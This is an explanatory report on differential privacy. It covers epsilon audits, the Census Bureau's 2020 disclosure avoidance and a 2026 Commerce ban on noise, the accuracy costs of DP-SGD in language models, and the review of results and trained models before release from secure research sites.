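A membership attack that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of records outside the training data can find at most 0.27 percent of the training records if epsilon is 1, and at most 0.74 percent if it is 2. An auditor can use the same relationship to calculate the lowest epsilon that fits an attack's results. Suppose the auditor creates 2,000 canaries, adds a random half to the training data, and runs the attack on all of them. It flags 200 of the 1,000 planted canaries and 10 of the others. The true-positive rate is 20 times the false-positive rate, so epsilon is probably at least ln(20), or about 3. If the developer claimed an epsilon of 2, the attack should have flagged no more than about 74 of the planted canaries, so there is an error in the code or the accounting.

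If the developer claimed an epsilon of 8, the same result would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't confirm it, because a better attack might find more leakage. Audits are least useful for large epsilons. With 1,000 outside canaries, the auditor can't measure a false-positive rate much below 0.1 percent, so even a perfect attack could show only that epsilon is at least about 7. To test a claim of 17 this way, the auditor would need tens of millions of canaries.

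Sinha and colleagues at Google ran a simpler check on VaultGemma. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about 1 million training samples and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near copies within 10 percent of the original. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training data. This is good evidence against the most obvious kind of leak, but it doesn't measure epsilon. VaultGemma is also less capable than its non-private counterpart, which may explain part of the difference.

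Buyers will often have to rely on the seller's own claims about a privacy guarantee. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identifying anyone in a database impossible. Differential privacy can't support that promise, because any useful release has an epsilon above zero and leaves some risk. To help organizations judge such claims consistently, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). The guidelines arrange the main considerations and hazards in a "differential privacy pyramid", according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*.

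Consistent evaluation matters because a smaller epsilon can give weaker protection if it covers less of a person's data. VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 covers less than 800 words of text, while the census's 17.14 covers everything the redistricting file draws from a person's record, apart from the invariants. If a contractor offers a benefits office a model with an epsilon of 2 per letter, the epsilon for a claimant with 20 letters on file is up to 40. The office should require the contract to state the unit of protection, the delta, and whether the privacy budget also covers later versions of the model.

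## What protection costs in accuracy

Every method of protecting confidential records makes the released data less accurate or less detailed. With differential privacy, an agency can calculate much of this loss before publishing.

### The same noise in a county and on a block

Suppose an agency publishes the population of one area, using the same kind of noise that protected the benefits count for Ann's street. The size of the noise depends on epsilon and not on how many people live in the area. The typical error (the standard deviation) is

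√(2*a*) / (1 − *a*), where *a* = *e*^−ε

| Epsilon | Typical error | Share of a county of 100,000 | Share of a block of 10 | Attacker's highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 people | 0.014% | 141% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 people | 0.003% | 28% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 1.4 people | 0.001% | 14% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.6 people | 0.0006% | 6% | 88.1% |

At an epsilon of 0.5, the county's figure is almost exact, while the block's is typically off by more than a quarter.

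Publishing more detail increases the error in each count. If the agency releases ten counts that all include the same people, and wants a total epsilon of 1, each count gets an epsilon of 0.1. The typical error rises from 1.4 people to 14.

Errors in block counts partly cancel when the counts are added together. If 10,000 blocks have ten residents each, and each count has an independent error of about 3 people, the total is off by about 3 × √10,000 = 300 people, or 0.3 percent. The Census Bureau's TopDown system is more accurate than this for counties because it also measures them directly, with typical noise of about two people. But neither effect helps much when a planner needs figures for a village of five blocks.

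### Errors in the 2020 data

Outsiders can't compare the 2020 tables with the true records, so they estimate the errors mainly from test runs on 2010 data. *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) does this and finds that TopDown's published counts were about as accurate as those produced by swapping. The errors from either method were generally no greater than other errors in the census, but they could be relatively large in places with few people. The noisy counts that TopDown starts from were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial residents.

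Those other errors can be large. The Bureau estimated from a follow-up survey that the 2020 Census missed, on balance, 4.99 percent of Hispanic residents, 3.30 percent of Black residents and 5.64 percent of American Indians living on reservations. The census overcounted non-Hispanic White residents by 1.64 percent. In a county with 20,000 Hispanic residents, the national rate would mean that about 1,000 of them were missed, far more than the noise adds or removes.

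TopDown's second phase, which removes negative numbers and makes the totals agree, also causes a bias that doesn't average out. Suppose 100 Asian residents of a town all live on one block, and 100 other blocks have none. The noise makes the count positive on about half of the empty blocks and negative on the rest. The program has to remove the negative counts, and it can't keep all the positive ones without exceeding the town's total of 100. If the typical noise is 3 people, the closest table that fits spreads about five of the 100 residents, on average, over the other blocks. Groups that live close together therefore tend to look slightly smaller and more spread out than they are.

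### The redistricting dispute

States use census counts to draw voting districts with equal populations and to check whether the districts give minority voters a fair chance under the Voting Rights Act. In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested how TopDown would affect this work, using trial data the Bureau released that April. They reported that the system undercounted precincts with a mix of races or parties, and that it would probably lead states to violate the "one person, one vote" standard. They also said it failed to prevent accurate predictions of a person's race.

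Abowd and colleagues answer the last point by saying the paper confuses breaches of confidentiality with ordinary inference, which would work just as well without the person's record. This is a good answer, but it doesn't address the undercount.

The Bureau dealt with that mainly by adding less noise. It raised the privacy-loss budget in June 2021, before states received the final data. Abowd and colleagues cite a study by two Bureau statisticians, Wright and Irimata, which found the final file fit for redistricting and Voting Rights Act cases. They also cite outside work by Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), which found TopDown about as useful as swapping for redistricting and better at protecting people. Kenny and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy in their 2024 study.

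The complaint about equal district populations is partly right. The Bureau left every block's total population unchanged in 2010 but not in 2020. A state that draws districts with equal published populations can no longer assume that those populations match the Bureau's own count. The difference is tiny for a congressional district of about 760,000 people, but it can matter for a town council whose districts have a few hundred.

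### More swapping or more suppression

The Bureau could have kept its older methods and used them more heavily. Abowd and colleagues tested this by applying several methods to the 2010 records and running their reconstruction attack on each set of resulting tables. One test swapped 5 percent of all housing units, and another swapped 50 percent. The table shows how many reconstructed records matched a real person's block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

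| Residents on the block | Original 2010 method | 5% swapped | 50% swapped | 2020 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74.0% | 94.9% | 53.0% | 8.0% |
| 10–49 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 56.7% | 18.2% |
| 100–249 | 92.2% | 89.8% | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7% | 90.6% | 76.4% | 76.0% |
| All blocks | 91.9% | 91.1% | 62.6% | 36.6% |

A low match rate means good protection but also unreliable tables for single blocks. It is weaker evidence of errors in tables for larger areas. If the system moves a resident to the next block, the record is wrong for both blocks but still right for the neighborhood.

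On the largest blocks, records match equally often under the 2020 system and 50 percent swapping. On the smallest, 8 percent of records match under the 2020 system and 53 percent under 50 percent swapping. Noise of a fixed size has its greatest effect where few people live, which is also where people are easiest to identify. The swapping tests treated large and small blocks alike, so the 5 percent test protected the smallest blocks less than the original 2010 method, which had concentrated on them.

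The difference is clearest for the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity set them apart from their neighbors and who were easiest to single out. Assuming an attacker who already knows everyone's address, sex and age, these are the results:

| Method | People whose race and ethnicity the attacker got right | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2010 method | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
| 5% swapped | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
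| 50% swapped | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 0.15 million | 21.8% |

Guessing in proportion to each group's share of the block is right 20.2 percent of the time, so the attack on the 2020 system is barely more accurate than guessing. But the team designed the attack for exact tables, and one built to allow for noise might do better.

Abowd and colleagues report that swapping at a 5 percent rate was about as accurate as the 2010 tables, but that swapping at a 50 percent rate was far less accurate than the 2020 system on most measures. Swapping makes neighborhoods look more alike. For example, a neighborhood of 4,000 people might be 80 percent Hispanic in a county that averages 20 percent. If the Bureau exchanged half of the neighborhood's households with typical ones from elsewhere in the county, the neighborhood would appear to be about 50 percent Hispanic. Adding noise of 40 people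 to the Hispanic count would change the figure by only one percentage point.

Suppression did worst for redistricting. Under the rules of the 1980 Census, the Bureau would have blanked up to 83.8 percent of the cells in the redistricting tables and withheld up to 87.7 percent of the tables for single blocks. States need block figures because the new district lines are not yet known when the Bureau publishes the data. Even this much suppression would not have guaranteed protection, because the 1980 rules did not include complementary suppressions, the extra blanks that stop readers from calculating a missing number.

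The people who ran these tests also helped build the 2020 system. But they published their code and detailed accuracy figures, so critics can check whether they chose measures that favored the system.

### The Commerce Department's ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce banned noise infusion in the statistics of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. The order, DAO 216-26, took effect the same day. It makes coarsening the preferred method for every product. The agencies may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

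The order does not apply to data the two agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or to paid work for clients that uses no protected records. It also can't override a statute, so the confidentiality rules in Title 13 still apply.

The order does not mention swapping or synthetic data, but the Census Bureau's August article, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, treats both as noise infusion. At a statistics conference that month, the Bureau's leaders said swapping is a kind of noise because it changes the values in protected records, even though nobody adds a random number (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). The Bureau may still use synthetic data to fill in missing answers or test software, but not as the final protection for a published product.

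Some random methods remain legal. With probabilistic rounding, an agency might give a count of 7 a 60 percent chance of being published as 5 and a 40 percent chance of being published as 10, so that the average is still 7. According to Hart, the Bureau allows this case by case but has ruled it out for the 2030 Census. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) explain in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the distinction is between methods that alter the underlying records and methods that leave them intact.

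The ban doesn't cover outside researchers who publish reports from a research data center. Bureau employees may also use other methods in journal articles, working papers and conference talks if they state that the views are their own. A professor could therefore use census records to publish a noisy table that the Bureau would have to withhold.

### The Department's reasons

The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal and declares noise inconsistent with that policy. It gives no evidence that the banned methods had made statistics less accurate than the permitted ones would. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said the order was meant to have the Bureau publish "more or less what it's collected", according to Hart. Officials also argued that noise is hard to explain to the public and that users can see and allow for the effects of coarsening and suppression.

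The point about visibility is strong against swapping, because the Bureau kept its swap rate secret and users could not estimate the damage. It is weaker against differential privacy, because the Bureau published the size and shape of the noise it used in 2020, although the second phase of TopDown makes the final errors harder to calculate.

Coarsened figures aren't necessarily more accurate than noisy ones. If the true counts are spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest 10 produces a typical error of 2.9 people, about the same as noise with an epsilon of 0.5. Rounding errors can also all go in the same direction. Suppose a school district covers 1,000 blocks with four children each. Rounded to the nearest 10, every block's count becomes zero, and so does the district total. If the Bureau instead added independent noise of about 3 to each block, the sum would be off by about 95 from the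 true total of 4,000.

A separate rounded total for the district would solve this problem, but the Bureau would have to know in advance which areas users needed. It would also have to check that the extra total didn't reveal anything when combined with the others.

### The objections

Dwork and the co-signers argue that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. They point out that it bans much more than differential privacy. The Bureau had added noise to its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which track local employment, since 2002, and had used swapping in the census since 1990. Desfontaines similarly argues that banning a tool doesn't remove the trade-off it was meant to manage. The Association of Public Data Users notes in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that even people who had opposed the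 Bureau's methods in 2020 were deeply concerned about the order.

The critics also object to how the Department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the decision apparently unprecedented and says the public had no chance to comment. Dwork and the co-signers say the Department bypassed legally required procedures. Jarosz and colleagues acknowledge that such internal orders don't normally require public comment, but report that many people at the August conference thought an order of this kind was inadequate for so large a change.

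Some critics suspect a political motive. Dwork and the co-signers quote a complaint from the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census, even if the census asked about it. They reply that Title 13 requires the Bureau to keep such answers secret. Jarosz and colleagues also report that leaked plans for 2030 use the order to justify dropping race and ethnicity from the census form. The redistricting file would then lack the information that courts need for Voting Rights Act cases.

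The Bureau's leaders say that their interpretation of Title 13 hasn't changed and that the law still forbids publishing anything that would allow reconstruction and re-identification. If they hold to this without using noise, they will have to publish less about small places. Hart lists how to measure disclosure risk under the new rules as an open question. One candidate is the solution variability that Abowd and colleagues calculated for 2010. It works on exact tables and also on rounded ones, where its equations become ranges. But unlike a privacy-loss budget, it doesn't account for what an attacker knows from other sources.

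### What data users may lose

National economic statistics will change little, because most of them already rely on suppression. Small places could lose the most. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, and warns that even county-level figures may be hard to publish for places that small. Schools that plan using the number of children of each age might get only counts for five- or ten-year age groups.

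Withholding a figure can do harm even when every published number is correct, and this harm is easy to overlook. Dwork and the co-signers repeat an example by the economist Nathan Goldschlag, in which the government withholds the number of brewery workers in a small county to protect the existing breweries. Someone who wants to open another brewery there can't judge the market and may give up the idea.

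Researchers can apply to use the full records at a research data center. Jarosz and colleagues report concerns about the cost and about whether the centers can handle more users. A small town without a statistician is unlikely to use these centers.

The American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households about topics such as income, education and housing, was the first large test. On August 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet set a release date for the survey's 2025 results because it was still assessing the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, protested to the Secretary of Commerce in September. The results came out on October 29, and the Census State Data Centers (2026) described them as the survey's first release under the new policy. The Census Bureau (2026) had announced that areas would need at least 65,000 people to appear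 in the main tables and 20,000 to appear in a simpler set, its usual minimums.

Areas that large are relatively easy to protect. The survey's five-year figures are harder to protect because they cover much smaller places. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the 2021–2025 figures in January 2027. Only one of those five years falls under the new rules, and the Bureau expects the 2025–2029 file to be the first five-year file without any added noise. Any loss of detail may therefore appear gradually.

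The 2030 Census is the hardest case. Before the order, the Census Bureau had begun comparing ten ways to protect block populations, according to *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. At least five are now banned, including three kinds of swapping. The Bureau plans to release trial data in 2027 and use public comments in its 2028 decisions. Jarosz and colleagues say the trial will include a simulated set of original records, so outsiders can measure both the errors and the protection.

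Officials have also warned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of voting-age residents, and block-level figures for only some areas.

### Does the ban cover trained models?

The order does not make clear whether the Census Bureau could release a model trained with DP-SGD. It defines noise infusion as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". Read literally, this definition doesn't cover DP-SGD, which adds noise to the calculations that set the model's weights and leaves the dataset unchanged.

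But Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau has interpreted the definition broadly to include all "formally private methods", a term that would normally cover DP-SGD. It is also unclear whether a model is a "statistical product". The federal definition they quote covers information products that estimate or forecast the characteristics of groups, so a model that predicts local unemployment would probably qualify, while one that helps staff sort letters might not.

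The order applies only to the two Commerce agencies. The army, the IRS and the health department can still train models with DP-SGD. An outside researcher who works with census records in a research data center can too, if the center approves the release.

### Accuracy with and without DP-SGD

Training a language model from scratch with differential privacy makes it much less accurate. Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights and an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of text, answered about 11 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, a same-sized Google model trained without differential privacy, answered about 40 percent correctly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, VaultGemma scored 26 percent, barely better than guessing, and Gemma 3 1B scored 38 percent. Google said that private training now produces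 models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

The private model also took far more computing. It processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, or about four passes through the data, while Google trained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion. The two models differ in other ways, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap in accuracy or computing.

DP-SGD needs very large batches because it adds noise to every weight. If the noise for each weight has a standard deviation of 1, the noise over a billion weights has a length of about 32,000, the square root of a billion. If clipping limits each example's gradient to a length of 1, the gradients in a batch of 100 examples can add up to a length of at most 100, which is far less than the noise. In a batch of 518,000, like VaultGemma's, they can add up to more than the noise if enough of them point in a similar direction.

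Few agencies have that many records, but fine-tuning needs much less data because the model has already learned the language. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, an older public model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 87.8 percent of the time with an epsilon of 6.7, compared with 90.2 percent without privacy. The loss was larger when they trained GPT-2 models on DART, a dataset for turning structured facts into sentences. The largest model scored 43.8 with privacy and 48.1 without it, on a measure of overlap with sentences written by people. The smallest scored 38.5 with privacy, so starting with a bigger model recovered some of the loss.

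Fine-tuning with DP-SGD also no longer needs much more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. In 2021, Li, Tramèr and colleagues showed how to clip each example's gradient without storing the gradients separately for most of the model.

These results may be too optimistic for government records. The tasks use ordinary English, which the models had already learned from public text, and have tens or hundreds of thousands of training examples. An agency with 3,000 case files full of its own abbreviations would probably lose more accuracy. The epsilon of 6.7 also applies to a single example, so a person with several files would have weaker protection.

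### Rare cases

Average accuracy does not show who is affected when protection makes a model less accurate. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that a model sometimes has to memorize individual examples to be as accurate as possible.

The argument starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning a large number of cases that are each very rare. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patients, of whom 20,000 have a combination of symptoms that no other patient in the data shares. The model can learn the right diagnosis for such a combination only from that one patient. Some of the combinations are flukes that will never recur, but others will, and nothing in the data shows which. Feldman proved that the loss in accuracy from ignoring such cases is at least

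τ × (number of one-off cases the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average share of future patients who will have a combination that appeared once in training. If τ is 1 in 100,000, a model that gets all 20,000 wrong loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. If nearly all the combinations are flukes, τ is close to zero and the model loses almost nothing.

Differential privacy is designed to prevent a model from learning things that appear in only a few records. Suppose a model choosing among 100 diagnoses would diagnose a certain patient correctly 1 percent of the time without her file. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, adding her file can raise this to at most 1% × *e*, or 2.7 percent. If three patients share the condition, the limit is 20 percent, and if four do, 55 percent. With five or more, the limit exceeds 100 percent and no longer prevents the model from learning the diagnosis.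 The model can therefore learn a common disease as well as before, but a disease with only one or two patients in the data is almost impossible to learn.

Experiments support both parts of the argument. Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that removing the most memorized pictures from a training set reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for small groups. In one test, a model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for Black faces than for White ones, and private training widened the gap. Clipping is part of the reason, because it shrinks large gradients the most, and unusual examples tend to have large gradients. Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) studied models for reading X-rays and predicting deaths in hospital,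 and found that large demographic groups disproportionately influenced the private models' predictions.

Public training data can reduce this loss of accuracy. If medical textbooks describe a rare disease, a model can learn about it from them before training on any patient's file. Public data doesn't help with patterns that appear only in confidential records, such as an unusual kind of tax fraud, and those patterns may be why the agency wanted a model.

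### Who should choose

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte take a standard economic approach, treating privacy and accuracy as two goods that an agency produces from the same records. For any method, a curve shows the greatest accuracy that the agency can achieve at each level of protection. They recommend the point on the curve where the public would value a little more privacy exactly as much as the accuracy lost to provide it. An agency can derive the curve mathematically, but to find the best point it must know how much people value each good, and Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that there is little evidence on this.

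Both sides of the dispute over the order accept part of this reasoning. Michael Hawes, a Census Bureau statistician, told the August conference that finding the balance is "inherently a policy decision". Hart adds that the Bureau had long presented its choice of epsilon as a technical matter when it was a judgment about acceptable risk. That criticism is fair for the Bureau's handling of the 2020 Census.

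Besides choosing a point on the curve between privacy and accuracy, the order bans methods, which can leave the agencies with a worse curve. If noise gives more accurate redistricting data than suppression at the same level of protection, banning noise makes people worse off whether they care more about privacy or accuracy. The Department's best reply is that the curve leaves out public trust, since people may reject figures they know were altered. This is possible, but Jarosz and colleagues report that officials offered only anecdotes to support it.

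Visible errors probably damage trust more than hidden ones, so a method can seem more accurate because its errors are harder to notice. Noise in the 2020 tables can put children on a block with no adults, or residents on a block with no occupied homes, and anyone can see that such figures are wrong. In 2010, the Bureau swapped a White couple on Liberty Island with an Asian household, and the table looked normal. The census also misses far more people than the noise moves, but those omissions don't produce odd figures in the tables.

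Accuracy lost to privacy protection is likely to be harder to notice in models than it was in the 2020 tables. When DP-SGD makes a model worse at recognizing a rare disease, the patient gets a wrong prediction that looks like any other, so nobody can trace it to the privacy setting. The people affected can't see or object to this loss unless the agency measures the model's accuracy for small groups, with and without DP-SGD, and publishes the results alongside epsilon.

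## Reviewing results and models before they leave a secure site

An agency can avoid much of this loss of accuracy by letting researchers analyze the full records in a secure site and checking what they want to take out. In the United States, the Census Bureau and its partners run such sites as Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). Britain calls its versions trusted research environments. Both countries designed their checks for tables and regressions, and the checks work badly for trained models. British researchers have therefore developed another approach, which includes attacking a model before its release.

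### One request, from proposal to release

Suppose an economist wants to use census records linked to tax data to study how factory closures affect workers' later earnings. She submits a proposal that lists the datasets she needs and explains how the work will benefit the Census Bureau's programs. According to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), no applicant has a right to approval.

If the Bureau accepts the project, it gives her Special Sworn Status. She then faces the same criminal penalties as the Bureau's employees for disclosing confidential information, and her duty to protect the records lasts for life.

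A researcher at a secure site works at a terminal without a hard drive, connected to the Census Bureau's servers, where all the data stay. The terminal has no internet access, and she can't bring in a laptop or a memory stick. She can't take handwritten notes out, or discuss an unreviewed result with her co-author over lunch. Even revealing that a certain firm is in the data counts as a disclosure. The Bureau lets some researchers connect remotely, if they and their projects qualify.

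When a researcher has results to publish, she submits them with a memo describing the groups of people behind each figure, and with counts showing that those groups are large enough. Under FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the center's administrator reviews the request and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who can approve most requests alone. The officer sends difficult cases, such as very large requests, small samples and results from unusual methods, to the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which sets the rules.

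Researchers should allow at least six weeks for a typical request, according to the 2026 handbook, down from eight in the 2024 edition. The economist can get approval in about a week if she only needs to tell a conference that closures reduce earnings and that the effect is statistically significant, without giving its size.

### The rules for numbers

FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) requires each figure to be based on at least three people, households or firms. For tax data, the minimums match the IRS ones described earlier, except that a national figure needs three firms instead of five. Business totals must also pass the p-percent rule.

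Researchers round most results to four significant digits, so average earnings of $48,273.61 become $48,270. They round counts of people or firms more heavily:

| True count | How the researcher reports it |
|---|---|
| Under 15 | "Fewer than 15" |
| 15–99 | Nearest 10 |
| 100–999 | Nearest 50 |
| 1,000–9,999 | Nearest 100 |
| 10,000–99,999 | Nearest 500 |
| 100,000–999,999 | Nearest 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 or more | Four significant digits |

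A median is usually one person's actual value, so the economist has to replace it with the average of at least 11 values around the middle. She can report the highest income in her data only if at least 11 people share it.

The hardest rule to follow concerns overlapping samples. Suppose the economist has published average sales of $10 million for 50 firms, and now wants to publish an average of $8.5 million for the same group without two firms that later closed. The 50 firms sold $500 million in total and the remaining 48 sold $408 million, so the two closed firms sold $92 million between them. Either one could subtract its own sales and learn the other's. The center treats the two firms as a sample, called an implicit sample, and refuses the request because two is below the minimum of three firms.

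Rounding the counts gives some extra protection here. The economist would report both 50 and 48 as 50, so a reader who didn't know the true counts could only place the two firms' sales between about $88 million and $98 million.

Regressions need similar checks. If a researcher estimates whether college graduates are more likely to find new work after a closure, she has to count the people in each of four groups: graduates who found work, graduates who didn't, non-graduates who found work, and non-graduates who didn't. If only two graduates failed to find work, the result fails the check, even if her sample has 10,000 people.

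The Bureau often also requires noise for areas with fewer people than the smallest state, and the Board has to approve the method each time. Outside researchers can still use noise because the Commerce Department's ban does not cover their reports.

The centers also limit the total number of results. An officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same sample if it has at least 30 people or firms per estimate. A sample of 30,000 people therefore allows 1,000 estimates before the Board has to review the next request. The economist keeps a running tally of everything she has released, so splitting a large request into smaller ones doesn't get around the limit. FSRDC says these limits guard against reconstruction attacks, like the one on the 2010 Census tables.

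### Fixed rules, judgment and software

British sites organize their controls under the Five Safes, a framework devised by the economist Felix Ritchie. The American economist went through much the same controls. Her proposal corresponds to "safe projects", her oath and training to "safe people", and the locked-down terminal to "safe settings". "Safe data" means removing names and giving researchers only the records they need, and "safe outputs" means reviewing the results. Since the site has already vetted its researchers, the final review mainly has to catch mistakes.

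Sites disagree about how strictly reviewers should apply the rules. Under a rules-based system, a result below the minimum count cannot leave the site. Under a principles-based system, the minimum is a starting point, and a reviewer can release a result that falls below it or block one that meets it. A fixed minimum of 10 would stop a researcher from reporting that a region has four hospitals, which anyone can look up, but would allow a table showing that all 40 patients at a clinic have the same infection. A good reviewer would reverse both decisions, but a tired or inexperienced one might not, and two reviewers might disagree. The American centers combine the two systems by having officers apply fixed limits and letting the Board use its judgment.

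Software can do part of the checking. *SACRO* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2023) describes a free program that British researchers built with the staff of several secure sites. A researcher types "acro" before an ordinary command in Python, R or Stata. The program produces the table and immediately reports which cells fail the site's rules, so the researcher can fix them before asking for a release. By default, it requires at least 10 people in a cell and flags any cell where the two largest contributors account for more than 90 percent of the total. The researcher can ask for an exception and explain why, and a reviewer sees the results, warnings and explanation together.

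Computers and people are good at different parts of reviewing results. A computer can easily check whether a few firms dominate each cell of a large table, which a person can hardly do by hand. Zeros are harder to check automatically. In a demonstration table about nursery admissions, the program flagged four cells, all of which appear as zero. The program can't easily tell a zero that reveals nothing, such as a count of pregnant men, from one like the zero in the earlier cannabis example, which reveals something about every student.

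When Smith and colleagues described it in 2023, the program also couldn't check for disclosures that arise from combining several tables. The older methods have the same weakness, as the brewery example showed, and the American centers rely on researchers and reviewers to catch these disclosures.

Smith and colleagues call manual checking a costly bottleneck, but they give no error rates for people or the software. Without them, it is hard to say whether fixed rules or judgment works better. A site could find out by planting known disclosures in a set of invented requests and counting how many its reviewers and the software catch.

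### Why these checks fail for models

British reviewers divide statistics into "safe" ones, which need little checking, and "unsafe" ones, such as tables of counts. They treat regression coefficients as safe, and the American centers also encourage researchers to take out regression results instead of large tables. A neural network resembles a very large regression, but it may not be as safe to release because, as explained earlier, it can have enough weights to fit individual people.

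Suppose a small network uses ten facts about each of 1,000 patients to predict an eleventh. If the network has two layers of 100 units each, it has 11,301 weights, more than the 11,000 numbers in the data. If each weight counted as an estimate, the American centers' minimum of 30 people per estimate would require 339,030 patients.

Rounding weights to four significant digits wouldn't help much either. Many large language models already run with only two or three, so nearly everything they had memorized would remain.

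Some models store training records outright. A nearest-neighbor model predicts a patient's outcome from what happened to the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep their records. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who died and patients who survived, and typically keeps the records closest to the boundary. The people near a boundary are often unusual, such as a young patient who died of a mild illness.

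A saved model can also contain things its developer never meant to release. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*, give as examples the names of variables and the state of the training program when it stopped, which lets someone resume training later. They also report on interviews with 14 secure sites in Britain and 6 elsewhere, none of which had a mature process for checking models. The sites relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

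A dishonest researcher could hide records in a model. Changing the last few digits of each weight barely affects the predictions, but in a model with a million weights those digits could hold thousands of short records. Ritchie and colleagues consider this kind of theft a real threat with models but pointless with ordinary statistics, which have little room to hide anything. The centers' rounding rule would help because it erases the last digits. Staff could also run the researcher's code themselves and release the resulting model, although the code could be written to make the model memorize records.

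### A tree with one patient in a leaf

A decision tree shows how an ordinary setting can expose someone. The tree predicts an outcome from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The training program chooses each question to separate people with different outcomes. Each final group is called a leaf, and its prediction is the share of its training patients who had the outcome.

Suppose a hospital researcher trains a decision tree on 1,000 patients to predict who has been treated for alcohol dependence. One branch contains the 12 veterinarians in the data. Only the oldest, a 54-year-old woman, was treated, and the next oldest is 51. The program splits the branch at age 52.5, which puts the 54-year-old in a leaf by herself. The tree now gives a 100 percent chance of treatment for any veterinarian older than 52.5 and 0 percent for younger ones.

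If the hospital had left her record out, the branch would have held 11 untreated veterinarians, and the tree would have predicted 0 percent for her. Her own record changed the prediction from 0 to 100 percent, so it is a leak by the leave-one-out standard. Common software also saves the number of patients in each leaf, so anyone with the file can see that her leaf describes a single person.

A decision tree consists mostly of cutoffs derived from the data, and these can also reveal a little about individual patients. When the program sets an age cutoff of 52.5, halfway between two patients' ages, someone who knows that the younger is 51 can work out that the older is 54. The American centers already guard against this kind of disclosure in computer code. They usually let a researcher take out a program that selects incomes over 100,000, but not one that selects incomes over 104,326, because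 that number probably came from the data.

The remedy is a minimum leaf size. If every leaf must have at least 10 patients, the program can't separate the 54-year-old from the other 11 veterinarians, and the tree gives each of the 12 a chance of 1 in 12, or 8 percent. Standard software allows leaves of one person unless the researcher changes the setting.

A minimum count doesn't prevent every disclosure. If all 12 veterinarians had been treated, their leaf would pass the test and still reveal that every one of them was treated. In a table, a reviewer could notice this and decide whether it matters. But a large tree can have many such leaves, and Ritchie and colleagues describe the question of how to judge them as unresolved.

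### The British recommendations

*Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) is the most detailed public guide to releasing models from secure sites. It comes from the GRAIMATTER project of DARE UK, a government-funded research program. The guide addresses three risks: a researcher accidentally leaves data in a model, a researcher deliberately hides data there, or an outsider attacks the model after its release.

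Most of the advice concerns decisions made before the final review. Researchers should discuss the type of model with the site when they apply, because a nearest-neighbor model may be impossible to release safely, however well it works. The committee that approves the project should hear about the risk and the planned protections. The guide also warns that data protection law may apply to the finished model, since a model may itself be personal data if someone can recover personal data from it.

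Before the work starts, the site should set aside some records that the researchers never receive, so that staff can later compare how the model behaves on these and on its training records. During the project, researchers can use versions of standard software that warn about risky settings. Models that store records, or that have enough weights to memorize them, need extra protection, such as training on grouped data or with differential privacy.

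When the researchers ask to take the model out, trained staff should attack it and keep a copy of the software that produced it, so that an auditor can recreate the model. If the release depends on limits on how people may query the model, a contract should say who enforces them, and an outside party should test whether they work. The guide also recommends a public register of released models.

This is a lot of work, and DARE UK doesn't expect any site to do all of it. DARE UK considered the worst cases and accepts that experience may show that simpler checks are enough.

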